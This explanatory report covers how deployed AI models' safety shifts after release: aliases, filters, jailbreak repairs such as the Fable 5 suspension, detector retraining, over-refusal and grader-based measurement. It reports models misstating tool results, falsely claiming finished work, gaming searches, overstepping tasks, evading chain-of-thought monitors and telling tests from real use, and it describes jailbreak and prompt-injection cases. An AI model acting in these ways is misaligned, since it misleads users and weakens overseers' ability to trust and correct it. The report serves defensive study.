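# How the safety of AI models changes after release, and when a model is ready to be the default

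## What can change after an AI model is released?

Most people use large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, through an online service that the developer runs on its own or a partner's computers. After release, the developer can replace the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training that turn an input into an answer. It can also change the instructions, filters and tools around the model. Attackers and ordinary users also keep finding out what the service will do. The service's safety can therefore improve or decline long after the tests done at launch, sometimes without a change in the product's name.

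Firms face this problem each time a new model appears. On 17 November 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it costs 20% less per token (the unit of text providers bill by) than GPT-6 Astra, released just under eleven weeks earlier. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI had held back the version in between, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it reported its work to the user.

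An insurer whose claims staff already use GPT-6 Astra, for example, can switch to a new model now, wait a few months while others find its faults, or keep the model it has. The new model may fix known weaknesses but introduce others that nobody has found yet. The old model has a track record, but part of that record may be due to filters and settings that the provider has since changed.

### The path of one request

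Suppose a claims handler asks the assistant to summarise a customer's file and draft a reply. The service first checks who is asking and what their account may use. The result can affect how the model behaves, so two people can send the same prompt to the same model weights and get different answers. For example, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can apply a stricter refusal boundary to users flagged as potentially high-risk.

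Next the service attaches a system prompt, a block of standing instructions that the model reads before the user's words. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company changed the system prompt for GPT-5.2 Instant on 22 January 2026 to make the model more conversational. The model kept its name. A classifier, a separate model that reads requests or answers and flags or blocks some of them, may then inspect the request. The filtering depends on where the firm buys access to the model. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), a study of nine model providers and seven hosting companies, notes that Microsoft's Azure cloud puts a content filter on OpenAI's models by default, and that OpenAI's own developer service does not apply that filter.

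A router selects which model answers a message. Before October 2025, ChatGPT's router sent messages that showed acute distress to slower reasoning models. On 3 October, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant and began sending many of these messages to it instead. In March 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.4 mini the fallback for paying customers who had reached their usage limit for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

The weights come in only at this point, and they run under settings that the provider also controls. One setting is how long a reasoning model works on a problem before it answers. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened that time for GPT-5.2 Thinking and mistakenly shortened the "Extended" option too. Customers who chose "Extended" got less thinking time under the same label for more than three weeks, until OpenAI fixed the mistake on 4 February.

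A model with tools can search the web, open the customer's file or run code, and the provider can add or withdraw tools. A second classifier may check the draft before the handler sees it. The service then logs the exchange, and the provider may examine it during the work or afterwards. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's *Changelog* lists automatic monitoring of agent work (tasks in which the model takes a series of actions by itself) that can stop a conversation for review. *Safeguards* are all the parts of this chain that limit harmful behaviour, including the safety training built into the weights.

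A provider can change anything outside a model's weights without renaming the model, and some providers change the weights too. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, makes one of the firmer promises. Its *Model IDs and versioning* states that the weights behind a given model ID never change, but that the router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic (the rule that picks each next word from the model's probabilities) can. Anthropic calls the resulting differences minor, which may be true on average, but a stricter classifier is not minor to a customer whose legitimate requests it blocks. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI fixed a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna handled images, kept both names, and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations.

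### Snapshots and aliases

A *snapshot* is one fixed set of weights with its own identifier, which usually contains a date. An *alias* is a model name that the provider can later point to a different snapshot. Anthropic's `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929` is a snapshot, and `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the most recent snapshot of that version. When a new snapshot came out, Anthropic typically pointed the alias to it within a week, and it advised customers to name a specific snapshot in production.

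The form of a model's name does not reliably show whether it is an alias or a snapshot. Anthropic dropped dates from its snapshot names starting with the Claude 4.6 generation, so `claude-sonnet-4-6` looks like an alias but is a snapshot. Developers can check using the request described in Anthropic's *Get a Model*, which returns the model ID behind an alias. At OpenAI, the alias `gpt-5.6` points to `gpt-5.6-sol`, and `chat-latest` points to whatever model ChatGPT currently offers its paying users. OpenAI pointed `chat-latest` to a different model on 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026. In the longest case Abraham and Bucknall document, the Chinese developer DeepSeek kept the name `deepseek-chat` for nineteen months while the model behind it changed across ten releases.

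Product names identify a model even less precisely. On 6 August 2026, OpenAI put an updated GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT but kept the July version in ChatGPT Work and in Codex, its coding product. Both versions had the same name, so OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) distinguishes them by month of release. OpenAI published this change, but providers also make silent updates, which are changes they do not publicly tie to a named version and date.

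### Safer than what?

The claim that a model "has become safer" can rest on any of three comparisons, and they answer different questions.

In a *fixed-snapshot comparison*, the weights stay the same while the system around them changes. If the insurer runs the same test requests against one snapshot in March and again in September, and the service blocks more of them in September, the increase comes from the filters, the prompt or the settings and isn't evidence about the weights. Anthropic similarly tells its customers that when a stable model ID starts to behave differently, the most likely cause is an update to the infrastructure.

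A *same-name comparison* tracks one product through its updates, regardless of which model snapshots it runs on. It reflects the changes that most users experience. When OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025, it compared the new version with the 15 August version and reported a 65 to 80% drop in responses that fell short of its standards for people in distress. In June 2025, by contrast, OpenAI withdrew an update to its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected a rise in flagged content. Returning traffic to the previous version in this way is called a rollback.

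A *successor comparison* compares a model with its replacement, such as OpenAI's comparison of GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. Buyers usually want this kind of comparison, but it is the hardest kind to interpret because a launch tends to bring new safeguards along with new weights. OpenAI says it has strengthened its protections against cyber abuse with every launch since February 2026. If the new service resists misuse better, the improvement may come from the model, the classifiers around it, or both.

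The same-name and successor comparisons can both be accurate and still point in different directions, as one row of figures from OpenAI's August 2026 document shows. OpenAI sent its models requests for severely dangerous biological help and measured the share of the models' own responses, with no monitoring around them, that did not break its policy. GPT-5.5 Thinking scored 0.958, the July version of GPT-5.6 Sol 0.943 and the August version 0.954. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore got safer between July and August by the same-name comparison, but was still slightly behind the older GPT-5.5 Thinking by the successor comparison. The scores differ by at most 1.5 percentage points, and OpenAI describes the July and August models as on par, so these differences are too small to be a reason for choosing one model over another.

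### Kinds of safety behaviour

Models also differ in which kinds of behaviour they handle safely. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. A *prompt injection* is a hostile instruction placed in material the model reads while it works, such as a web page or an attachment. For each of five kinds of behaviour, the table gives an imagined failure at the insurer and OpenAI's own account of how GPT-6 Astra compares with GPT-5.6 Sol.

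| Behaviour | A failure at the insurer | GPT-6 Astra against GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | Helps a caller invent an accident | Better, with fewer needless refusals |
| Resisting attack | Obeys an instruction hidden in a claimant's document | Better against jailbreaks and prompt injections |
| Staying within the authorised task | Approves a payment when the handler asked for a draft letter | Better; about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding-agent tasks |
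| Reporting honestly | Claims to have checked a policy that it never opened | Worse on the nearest measure: its written reasoning gives monitors less to go on |
| Protecting data | Copies one customer's medical details into another's letter | Better; less likely to lose data or take excessive access in simulated office work |

On OpenAI's evidence, GPT-6 Astra misbehaves less often than its predecessor but is harder to catch when it tries to hide something. For honest reporting, OpenAI measured what the model writes in its chain of thought, the working text it produces before an answer. The worrying findings come largely from tests in which the company instructed the model to evade its monitors, which is quite different from misleading a claims handler. They still matter because reading the chain of thought is one of the ways a provider catches failures that training has not removed.

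In August 2026, ChatGPT replaced GPT-5.5 Instant with GPT-5.6 Sol for everyday chat. The new model made roughly 60% fewer factual errors on prompts chosen to provoke mistakes, but it did significantly worse in simulated conversations about self-harm. OpenAI saw no matching increase in bad responses when it tried the model on live traffic, and said it would investigate the discrepancy. On the published figures, a firm with a legal research tool would probably welcome this update, while a university running a student support line would have good reason to wait until OpenAI had explained the self-harm result. Neither could have learned from an overall safety score that factual accuracy had improved while performance on self-harm conversations had worsened.

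### Risk can grow around an unchanged model

A model can become riskier to rely on even if it doesn't change. Attackers share what they learn, so someone may discover a jailbreak in the fourth month that works against the same weights that passed every test in the first. OpenAI tests new models against a growing list of jailbreaks it found in earlier periods.

Users also start giving a model tasks where its mistakes matter more. The insurer might begin by having the model summarise files and later connect it to the payment system. The model would be just as likely to overstep an instruction as before, but doing so could now result in an unauthorised payment instead of an unnecessary paragraph.

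The number of requests can also change. If a failure occurs once in 100,000 requests, the insurer would see it about once every hundred days at 1,000 requests a day, and a month-long pilot would most likely miss it. At 200,000 requests a day, it would occur about twice a day. Heavier use also gives attackers more reason to target the model.

### Default deployment

Volume is one reason to separate two decisions that firms often make together. *Permitted use* means that people may pick a model, and *default deployment* means that users or systems get it unless someone chooses another. People who pick a new model know it is new, and many will be watching for problems. A default also reaches people who never thought about which model to use, and automated processes that nobody is watching. OpenAI made GPT-5.6 Luna the default for ChatGPT's free users (*Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, 2026),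 who did not have to do anything to receive it.

In business software, the default is often a setting that someone chose once and forgot. Microsoft lets customers of its cloud service choose an upgrade policy for each standard deployment of a model. One policy moves the application to a new default version as soon as there is one. Another upgrades it only when the current version retires. Customers can also turn off automatic upgrades, but then the application stops working at retirement unless they have upgraded it by hand. For OpenAI's models, Microsoft gives at least two weeks' notice before a new version becomes the default, and it keeps the previous major version available until its retirement date. The insurer can therefore stay on its old model until that model retires, but two weeks is a short time to retest a claims process.

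### When the weights are public

All of this assumes that the provider holds the weights. Some developers publish theirs for anyone to download. OpenAI did so in August 2025 with gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, which it designed for teams that want to run and customise a model on their own infrastructure or through a hosting company. A developer cannot recall such a model or patch the copies already downloaded. It can publish a repaired version, but each operator decides whether to install it or keep the unrepaired one. The operator also becomes responsible for the account checks, classifiers and logs on the path of a request, and may leave them out.

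Copies of the same public model can behave differently from one host to the next. Hosts often save memory by storing weights at reduced numerical precision, which is called quantization and can affect the answers. Abraham and Bucknall found that one host, Together AI, publishes the precision at which it serves gpt-oss-120b, while another, Groq, does not. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* reviews 13 providers' documentation and includes some small experiments. It reports differences between services offering DeepSeek V3, another model with public weights, but could not trace them to a particular cause. A firm that runs its own copy avoids that uncertainty, since the weights change only when the firm changes them, but it also has to learn about new attacks and respond to them itself.

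## How do developers repair a model's safety after release?

When someone finds a way past a model's safeguards, the provider usually repairs the service around the model first and changes the model's weights later, if at all. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) note in *JailbreaksOverTime* that retraining a large model is slow and expensive, so its safety training is often months behind the latest jailbreaks. A provider can update a separate classifier far more often. It is hard to build a fix that stops more than the reported request and still lets ordinary requests through.

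### From a report to a fix

A repair starts with a report, which may come from a customer, an outside researcher or the provider's own monitoring. Some companies also go looking. Cisco, which sells filters for other firms' AI systems, runs a nightly search of research papers, security blogs and vulnerability databases. As Swanda, Chang and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model Attacks*, Cisco's software then gives each find a priority between 0 and 5:

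P = (T + 0.5M + S + 0.5E) / 3

T is the priority Cisco assigns to the attack technique, M is the priority of the models it affects, and S is the credibility of the source. E combines how easily someone could use the attack with how easily Cisco could build a detector for it. Analysts review finds that score above a threshold. Prompt injection ranks high because it is common and can do serious damage. A preprint scores lower on credibility because nobody has peer-reviewed it.

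Engineers then reproduce the failure, which is easier if they have the exchange in which it happened. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company requires 30-day retention of customer data for Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026, so that it can study and fix jailbreaks. Anthropic concedes that this requirement has hurt it with customers. An insurer using the model, for example, would have to accept that the provider keeps its claimants' details for a month.

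A filter trained on a single reported example may learn little beyond its wording, so engineers generate similar cases. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) had a language model summarise the strategy behind an observed jailbreak and write new attacks in the same style aimed at different harmful requests. They produced 1,000 attacks for each strategy. Generating more attacks greatly improved the best defence, while using a more capable model to write them brought only modest gains overall.

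Cisco makes its repairs in two stages. To block an attack, analysts first write a pattern rule, which blocks text with certain features and needs no training. They test the rule on a collection of prompts to check that it does not block legitimate ones, then release it. Cisco also adds the attack to the training data for its detection models, which recognise rewordings better but take longer to update. Swanda and colleagues warn that a retrained detector may block requests that the previous version allowed. Cisco therefore tests new versions alongside the live one before relying on them, and keeps old versions so that it can roll back.

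### Five kinds of fix

A filter is one of several places where developers can make the repair. The table compares the main options, but its ratings are rough because they depend heavily on the failure.

| Fix | Speed | Breadth | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the system prompt | Fastest, because it only means editing text | Whatever the model will reliably do on instruction | Can shift tone or answers on unrelated requests |
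| Add or retrain a classifier | Days to weeks | One wording or a whole class, depending on the training examples | Blocks some legitimate requests |
| Retrain the model | Often months | Potentially broadest; the change stays with the weights wherever they run | Can alter behaviour that had nothing to do with the failure |
| Route requests to another model | Fast if a suitable model is already running | Any topic the router can recognise | Users get a weaker answer |
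| Ban accounts | Immediate once the provider has identified the user | One user at a time | A mistaken ban cuts off a legitimate customer |

Anthropic has used the system prompt to give a model facts it could not have learned in training. For example, a notice that Willison (2026) reproduced told Claude about Fable 5's suspension, which happened after Claude's training data ended. Instructions work well for filling gaps in knowledge, but they protect less well against a determined attacker, because the attacker is also writing instructions to the model.

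Banning a user's account doesn't fix the weakness in the model that they exploited. OpenAI reports that some people it has banned for illegal activity try to return with new accounts, and its investigators watch for them. Bans still make sense alongside a technical fix, particularly when a few users cause much of the harm.

### The suspension and return of Claude Fable 5

Fable 5 went through a full repair in under three weeks, with the US government involved. Anthropic released it on 9 June 2026 alongside Mythos 5, which was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of approved partners. Before launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own teams had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards. None of them found a *universal jailbreak*, which unlocks a wide range of harmful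 behaviour.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a narrower finding by researchers at Amazon, who got the model to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report, and at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. An insurer that had just made Fable 5 its default would have lost access that evening and had to switch to another model.

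The government cited national security. According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details of the concern, and the company had received only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak. The government was probably worried that anyone who removed Fable 5's safeguards altogether would have the abilities of Mythos 5, the same model with weaker safeguards. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts.

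Anthropic replied that nobody had come close to doing so. It gave the same problems to other models and found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable 5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on the exploit could reproduce the demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed no capability unique to Mythos 5 and involved only routine defensive work. It also argued on 12 June that no developer could launch anything new if a narrow jailbreak were enough reason to recall a model.

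The comparison is good evidence about the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, but weaker evidence about what the same technique might have found in harder code, which is what a government would want to know. "Routine" is also a poor description of the exploit. Even if many other models could have produced it, exploit development is among the uses that Fable 5's classifiers are supposed to block, according to a list Anthropic published after the model's return.

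Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier, and reported that it blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. The company says the answers in the remaining cases may contain some information, but too little to help an attacker. When the classifier flags a request, the service notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8. The government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes commerce secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

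Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards from before and after the repair and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That is reassuring about Fable 5 in general, but it does not show how much the new classifier added. The 99% figure applies only to the specific technique that Amazon reported. The new classifier also flags customers' harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* described the models as returning with added limitations. Anyone who had tested Fable 5 on programming work in its first three days would have needed to test it again in July, although its name was the same.

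### How serious is a jailbreak?

Much of the June dispute was about how serious one finding was, and the industry had no agreed way to measure that. Anthropic has since published an early draft of a scale, on which it is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, or CJS, runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four points:

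- *Capability gain:* how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- *Breadth:* how many different targets or kinds of attack it works for.
- *Ease of weaponization:* how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- *Discoverability:* how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Otherwise the assessors add up the four scores to get a provisional level. They cannot lower that level, but they can raise it, for example when no quick fix exists or when the jailbreak becomes more dangerous in combination with another unfixed one. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms their severity.

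The capability gain from a jailbreak depends on when it happens. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a real software vulnerability. If a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell in December 2021, and no other tool could have found it then, the jailbreak would have been serious. A jailbroken model that does the same today gives an attacker no added capability, because every scanner detects the vulnerability.

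Scoring jailbreaks this way makes sense because if free tools already find a flaw, stopping Fable 5 from finding it hinders the people who would fix it and barely slows an attacker. But the rule also adopts Anthropic's position in the June dispute. If Anthropic's tests of Amazon's finding were right, the jailbreak added no capability and would presumably have scored CJS-0. The score therefore depends heavily on who picks the comparison models and how hard they try to get the same result from them. The baseline also moves. Each time a rival releases a more capable model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of every other model are rated less severe, even though attackers as a group have become better equipped.

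### Fixing one phrasing or a class of failures

The draft scale covers only cybersecurity, and many failures lie outside it. In May 2026 Mindgard, a British company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, told OpenAI that a slightly altered version of a widely shared prompt led ChatGPT to make gruesome and sexualised images, though the prompt did not ask for them. Mindgard first received an automated reply, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Rushes To Stop ChatGPT Creating Fake 'S\*\* Crime Scene' Images*. Mindgard's researchers believe OpenAI later tried to block the prompt, and they got round the block with minor changes. The BBC reviewed images made by GPT-5.4 and contacted OpenAI, which then added safeguards against "this type of prompt". The researchers reported that further small changes still produced disturbing images.

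According to Mindgard, the first repair addressed a particular phrasing. But the failure was that the model produced the pictures at all, since OpenAI's policies already prohibited sexual violence and most extreme gore, however the user asked for them. Developers who filter prompts have to anticipate every wording that might lead to such a picture. The wording matters much less if they check the finished image instead, but OpenAI permits some sensitive material in science, history, news and art, and a picture alone may not show which of these it belongs to. The weakness may not be limited to OpenAI. In July, Mindgard told Axios that the same jailbreak worked on Grok, SpaceXAI's assistant (*Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images*, 2026).

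Peng and colleagues compared the two sorts of repair. They attacked three models, each behind a filter for incoming prompts, with six jailbreak strategies. They gave each defence as few as one successful example of each strategy, plus the generated variations. They then measured the attack success rate, the share of attempts that obtain the prohibited behaviour, for new attacks of the kinds the defence had been given and for variants it had not.

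Retraining the filter worked best. Given one example of each attack strategy, this method cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on familiar attacks and by 93.6% on unseen variants. Pattern rules written by a language model cut the rate more than fifteenfold on familiar attacks, but they lost much more of their effect on the variants than the retrained filter did. This supports Cisco's practice of releasing a rule first as a stopgap and retraining afterwards. A provider that stops at the rule risks the same problem OpenAI had with Mindgard's prompt.

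The 2024 experiment used models that were current at the time, such as GPT-4o. Peng and colleagues also assumed that the provider can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, which is harder when the harm is subtle. They chose the unseen variants themselves, whereas a real attacker could keep probing the repaired filter until something worked. The percentages are best read as showing how well a good repair blocks the next few attempts to copy a known jailbreak.

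### Why a filter needs regular retraining

Even a good filter loses accuracy as attacks change. To measure how fast, Piet and colleagues collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests, all dated between February and December 2023. About 900 of the jailbreaks came from online forums and prompt-sharing sites. The researchers simulated the other 3,000 by drawing ten a day from a set of 76 distinct jailbreaks, favouring those that were popular or gaining popularity at the time. They took the 76 from archived copies of a website where users voted on which jailbreaks worked.

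Researchers trained a jailbreak detector on the first month of prompts and did not update it. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. Each week, a second detector labelled the new prompts itself, added them to its training data and retrained on the larger set. With both detectors set to flag one harmless request in a thousand, the retrained one caught 99.7% of jailbreaks over the whole period and the fixed one caught 95.8%. Having people label every prompt did not improve the results further.

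With self-labelling, a detector that starts out inaccurate will be retrained on its own mistakes. When Piet and colleagues started a detector with only one week of human labels, it caught 97.3% of jailbreaks at a looser setting, compared with 99.8% for a version that kept receiving human labels. The method also depends on attacks changing gradually. On two kinds of automated attack absent from its data, the retrained detector caught only 10% and 14% of the attempts that produced harmful answers.

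For such cases the researchers built a second tool, which looks at what a prompt does. When a model gives a harmful answer, the tool separates the reusable trick from the particular request and tries the trick on ten other harmful questions. If the answers cover at least five kinds of harm, it reports a jailbreak. The tool caught 51% and 79% of the same attempts. It raises too many false alarms to block requests by itself, but analysts can use it to find what to add to the next round of training.

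The measured decay is probably lower than it would be for a service that attackers are targeting today. Most of the jailbreaks are simulated, all of the data are from 2023, and the study assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or try to beat it. People attacking a commercial filter notice when their prompts stop working. The result still gives customers reason to ask a provider when it last retrained its filter and on what data.

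### Over-refusal

Every fix that blocks requests will block some legitimate ones, which is called *over-refusal*. Even a small error rate can block many legitimate requests because they vastly outnumber attacks. Suppose the insurer handles 200,000 requests a day, of which 20 are jailbreaks. A detector as good as the retrained one above would catch nearly all 20 and also stop about 200 legitimate requests. A detector with a 1% false alarm rate would stop about 2,000.

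A team can make almost any filter look more secure by having it block more, so a block rate means little without the false alarm rate. Peng and colleagues therefore adjusted their retrained filter's threshold to match the original system's refusal rate. They then tested it on WildChat, a collection of real user queries, and found only a minimal increase in refusals. They caution that the filter had also trained on harmless queries from WildChat, which probably made the result look better.

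Anthropic chose to over-refuse when it launched Fable 5. It set the cyber classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that an attacker who got slightly past the boundary would still be some distance from anything dangerous. Anthropic calls this buffer a *safety margin* and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The biology filter was even stricter and blocked almost every biology query. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* reports that, according to Anthropic at launch, Fable 5 handed requests to a weaker model in under 5% of sessions across all topics. The rate would probably be higher for a health insurer, whose staff ask about symptoms and test results all day.

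On 7 August 2026 Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in the company's own testing the change cut biology-related fallbacks, in which the service switches to a weaker model, by about 85%. Anthropic had spent several weeks rewriting the rules for what the classifier should block, with advice from inside and outside experts. It then used those rules to produce new training data and retrained the classifier. Questions about lab results and symptoms now mostly stay with Fable 5. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to another model, which by August was Opus 5.

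When a repair loosens a safeguard, the developer needs to check that dangerous requests are still blocked. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but it gave no rate to compare with the 85%. The insurer could confirm the benefit within a day by rerunning its own medical questions. It would have to take Anthropic's word that dangerous requests are still blocked, since few customers have the expertise or permission to test whether a model will help make a biological weapon.

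## How is a model's behaviour measured once people are using it?

Anthropic's 85% figure for its loosened biology classifier came from the company's own testing. Such a test measures how a service handles a chosen set of prompts, but not how often it fails in ordinary use, because customers may send similar prompts often or rarely. To measure the failure rate in ordinary use, a provider has to examine real conversations. The rate it reports then depends on which conversations it examined and how reliably it recognised failures, and errors in either can be larger than the difference between two models.

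### From a conversation to a rate

The provider first draws a random sample of conversations. Conversations that users complained about help find faults, but they contain far more failures than usual, so they cannot show how common a fault is.

It then removes details that identify people. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations at OpenAI after software had removed account identifiers and other identifying information. Deleting names may not be enough, because the timestamps and details in an AI agent's activity record could help someone identify the user, according to a warning cited in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Removing more information protects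 people better but makes the assistant's behaviour harder to judge. If the software deletes every date and sum from the insurer's conversations, nobody can tell whether the assistant copied them correctly.

People cannot read hundreds of thousands of conversations, so a *grader*, usually another language model with written instructions, then checks each answer for a particular failure. To find out how reliable the grader is, people label a smaller set of answers themselves and measure the share of bad answers that the grader catches and the share of good answers that it wrongly flags.

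Finally, the provider counts the flags, corrects for the grader's errors and divides by the number of answers. OpenAI reports failures per 100,000 answers. The same failures would give a higher rate per conversation, since one conversation can contain dozens of answers. Two providers' figures are therefore comparable only if they use the same unit.

### Why most alarms about a rare failure are false

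When failures are rare, even a very good grader can flag more good answers than bad ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a model gives 10 bad answers in every 100,000, and that the grader catches 95% of bad answers and wrongly flags only 0.1% of good ones. It will flag nine or ten of the bad answers and about 100 of the 99,990 good ones. More than 90% of its flags will be wrong, and a provider that counted flags would report about 110 failures per 100,000 instead of 10. If 1% of answers were bad, the same grader would flag 950 bad answers and 99 good ones per 100,000, so about 90% of its flags would be correct.

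A provider that knows the grader's error rates can correct the count:

true rate = (share flagged − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate)

In the example, (0.1095% − 0.1%) / (95% − 0.1%) gives 0.01%, or 10 per 100,000. But a small error in the grader's false-flag rate, the share of good answers it flags, can change this estimate a lot. If the provider believes the rate is 0.1% but it is actually 0.11%, the formula gives about 20 per 100,000, twice the true figure. If it is actually 0.09%, the result is slightly below zero. To measure the false-flag rate that precisely, people would have to check something like 100,000 good answers by hand.

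People have much less work if they recheck only the flagged answers, about 110 in every 100,000 here. This removes the false alarms but doesn't find the failures that the grader missed.

False alarms also make changes in the true rate harder to notice. If the true rate doubled from 10 to 20, the number of flags would rise from about 110 to 119, so a provider watching the raw count would see only a 9% increase. Even that assumes the grader makes the same mistakes about both versions of the model, which it may not if the new version writes differently.

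### Simulating a release with old conversations

Monitoring of this kind finds a problem only after users have encountered it. Williams and colleagues tested whether OpenAI could use the conversations it already had to predict how often a new model would misbehave. They call their method *deployment simulation*. For example, if someone asked GPT-5.2 about train times and then how to get a refund, the simulation keeps the conversation up to and including the refund question, discards GPT-5.2's reply and has the candidate model, GPT-5.4, answer instead.

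The researchers sampled users' messages at random and generated only the next answer, because early experiments with longer simulated conversations had not improved the estimates much. They then used an automated audit to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had been tracking. For each kind, they held the grader's instructions constant and used the share of flagged answers as the forecast. After the release, they applied the same graders to real answers from the new model.

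The study covered four deployments of "Thinking" models between August 2025 and March 2026, with about 200,000 conversations each for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and 700,000 for GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven concerned disallowed content and harmful responses to vulnerable users. The other nine included inventing facts, lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished work. For these nine, the grader could also read the model's chain of thought.

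Another advantage of real conversations over written tests is that models can often tell when they are being tested and may then behave differently. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to sort records of its own work into tests and real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of the records in every group of traditional tests as tests. It labelled only 5.4% of real conversations as tests, and its rate for simulated conversations was much closer to that figure than to the rate for traditional tests.

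### How good were the forecasts?

The researchers first tested whether the simulation could predict if a rate would rise or fall. They compared it with OpenAI's older method, which uses prompts that had made earlier models misbehave and covers only nine of the 20 categories. In those nine, when the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time and the older method 54%. Across all 20 categories, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes that large.

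The comparison is less decisive than the percentages make it look, because it covers only 13 changes. The simulation got 12 right and the older method got 7. Three of the older method's six misses were in extremism, where it recorded no failures for any model and so could not indicate a direction. When the researchers included small changes as well, the simulation got 20 of 27 right and the older method got 16.

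Predicting the actual rate was harder. The table shows five of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, in flagged answers per 100,000.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning indicates is untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
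| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

GPT-5.4 lied about its tools three times as often as GPT-5.2 did. The simulation predicted this increase almost exactly, while an assumption of no change would have missed it. The worst forecast was for what OpenAI calls *calculator hacking*, in the last row. The simulation predicted a large fall, but the rate more than tripled and was 21 times higher than the forecast. Williams and colleagues concede that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

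The researchers traced most of the large errors to differences between the simulation and the live service. They had GPT-5.4 answer its own users' messages again inside the simulation, and its failure rates still did not match those in the live service. They suspect the cause was the software they used to generate the answers, which they have since changed. They calculate that without such differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

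Over all 20 categories, the simulation did not beat the simplest forecast, that each rate would stay the same as under GPT-5.2. The simulation was closer in 11 categories, but its average score was no better. Many rates barely changed between the two models, so "no change" was hard to improve on for those. Among the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer in eight. A developer deciding whether to release a model mostly needs warning of large changes, which a "no change" forecast cannot give. But the developer doesn't know beforehand which categories will change, and the calculator forecast would have wrongly reassured it.

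How the researchers ran the test makes these results easier to trust. They registered their forecasts and scoring rules before GPT-5.4's release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April 2026, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the results. They later found they had recorded GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. With the wrong number, the simulation had scored slightly better on average than "no change", but the difference was not statistically significant. They published the corrected result, which was slightly worse.

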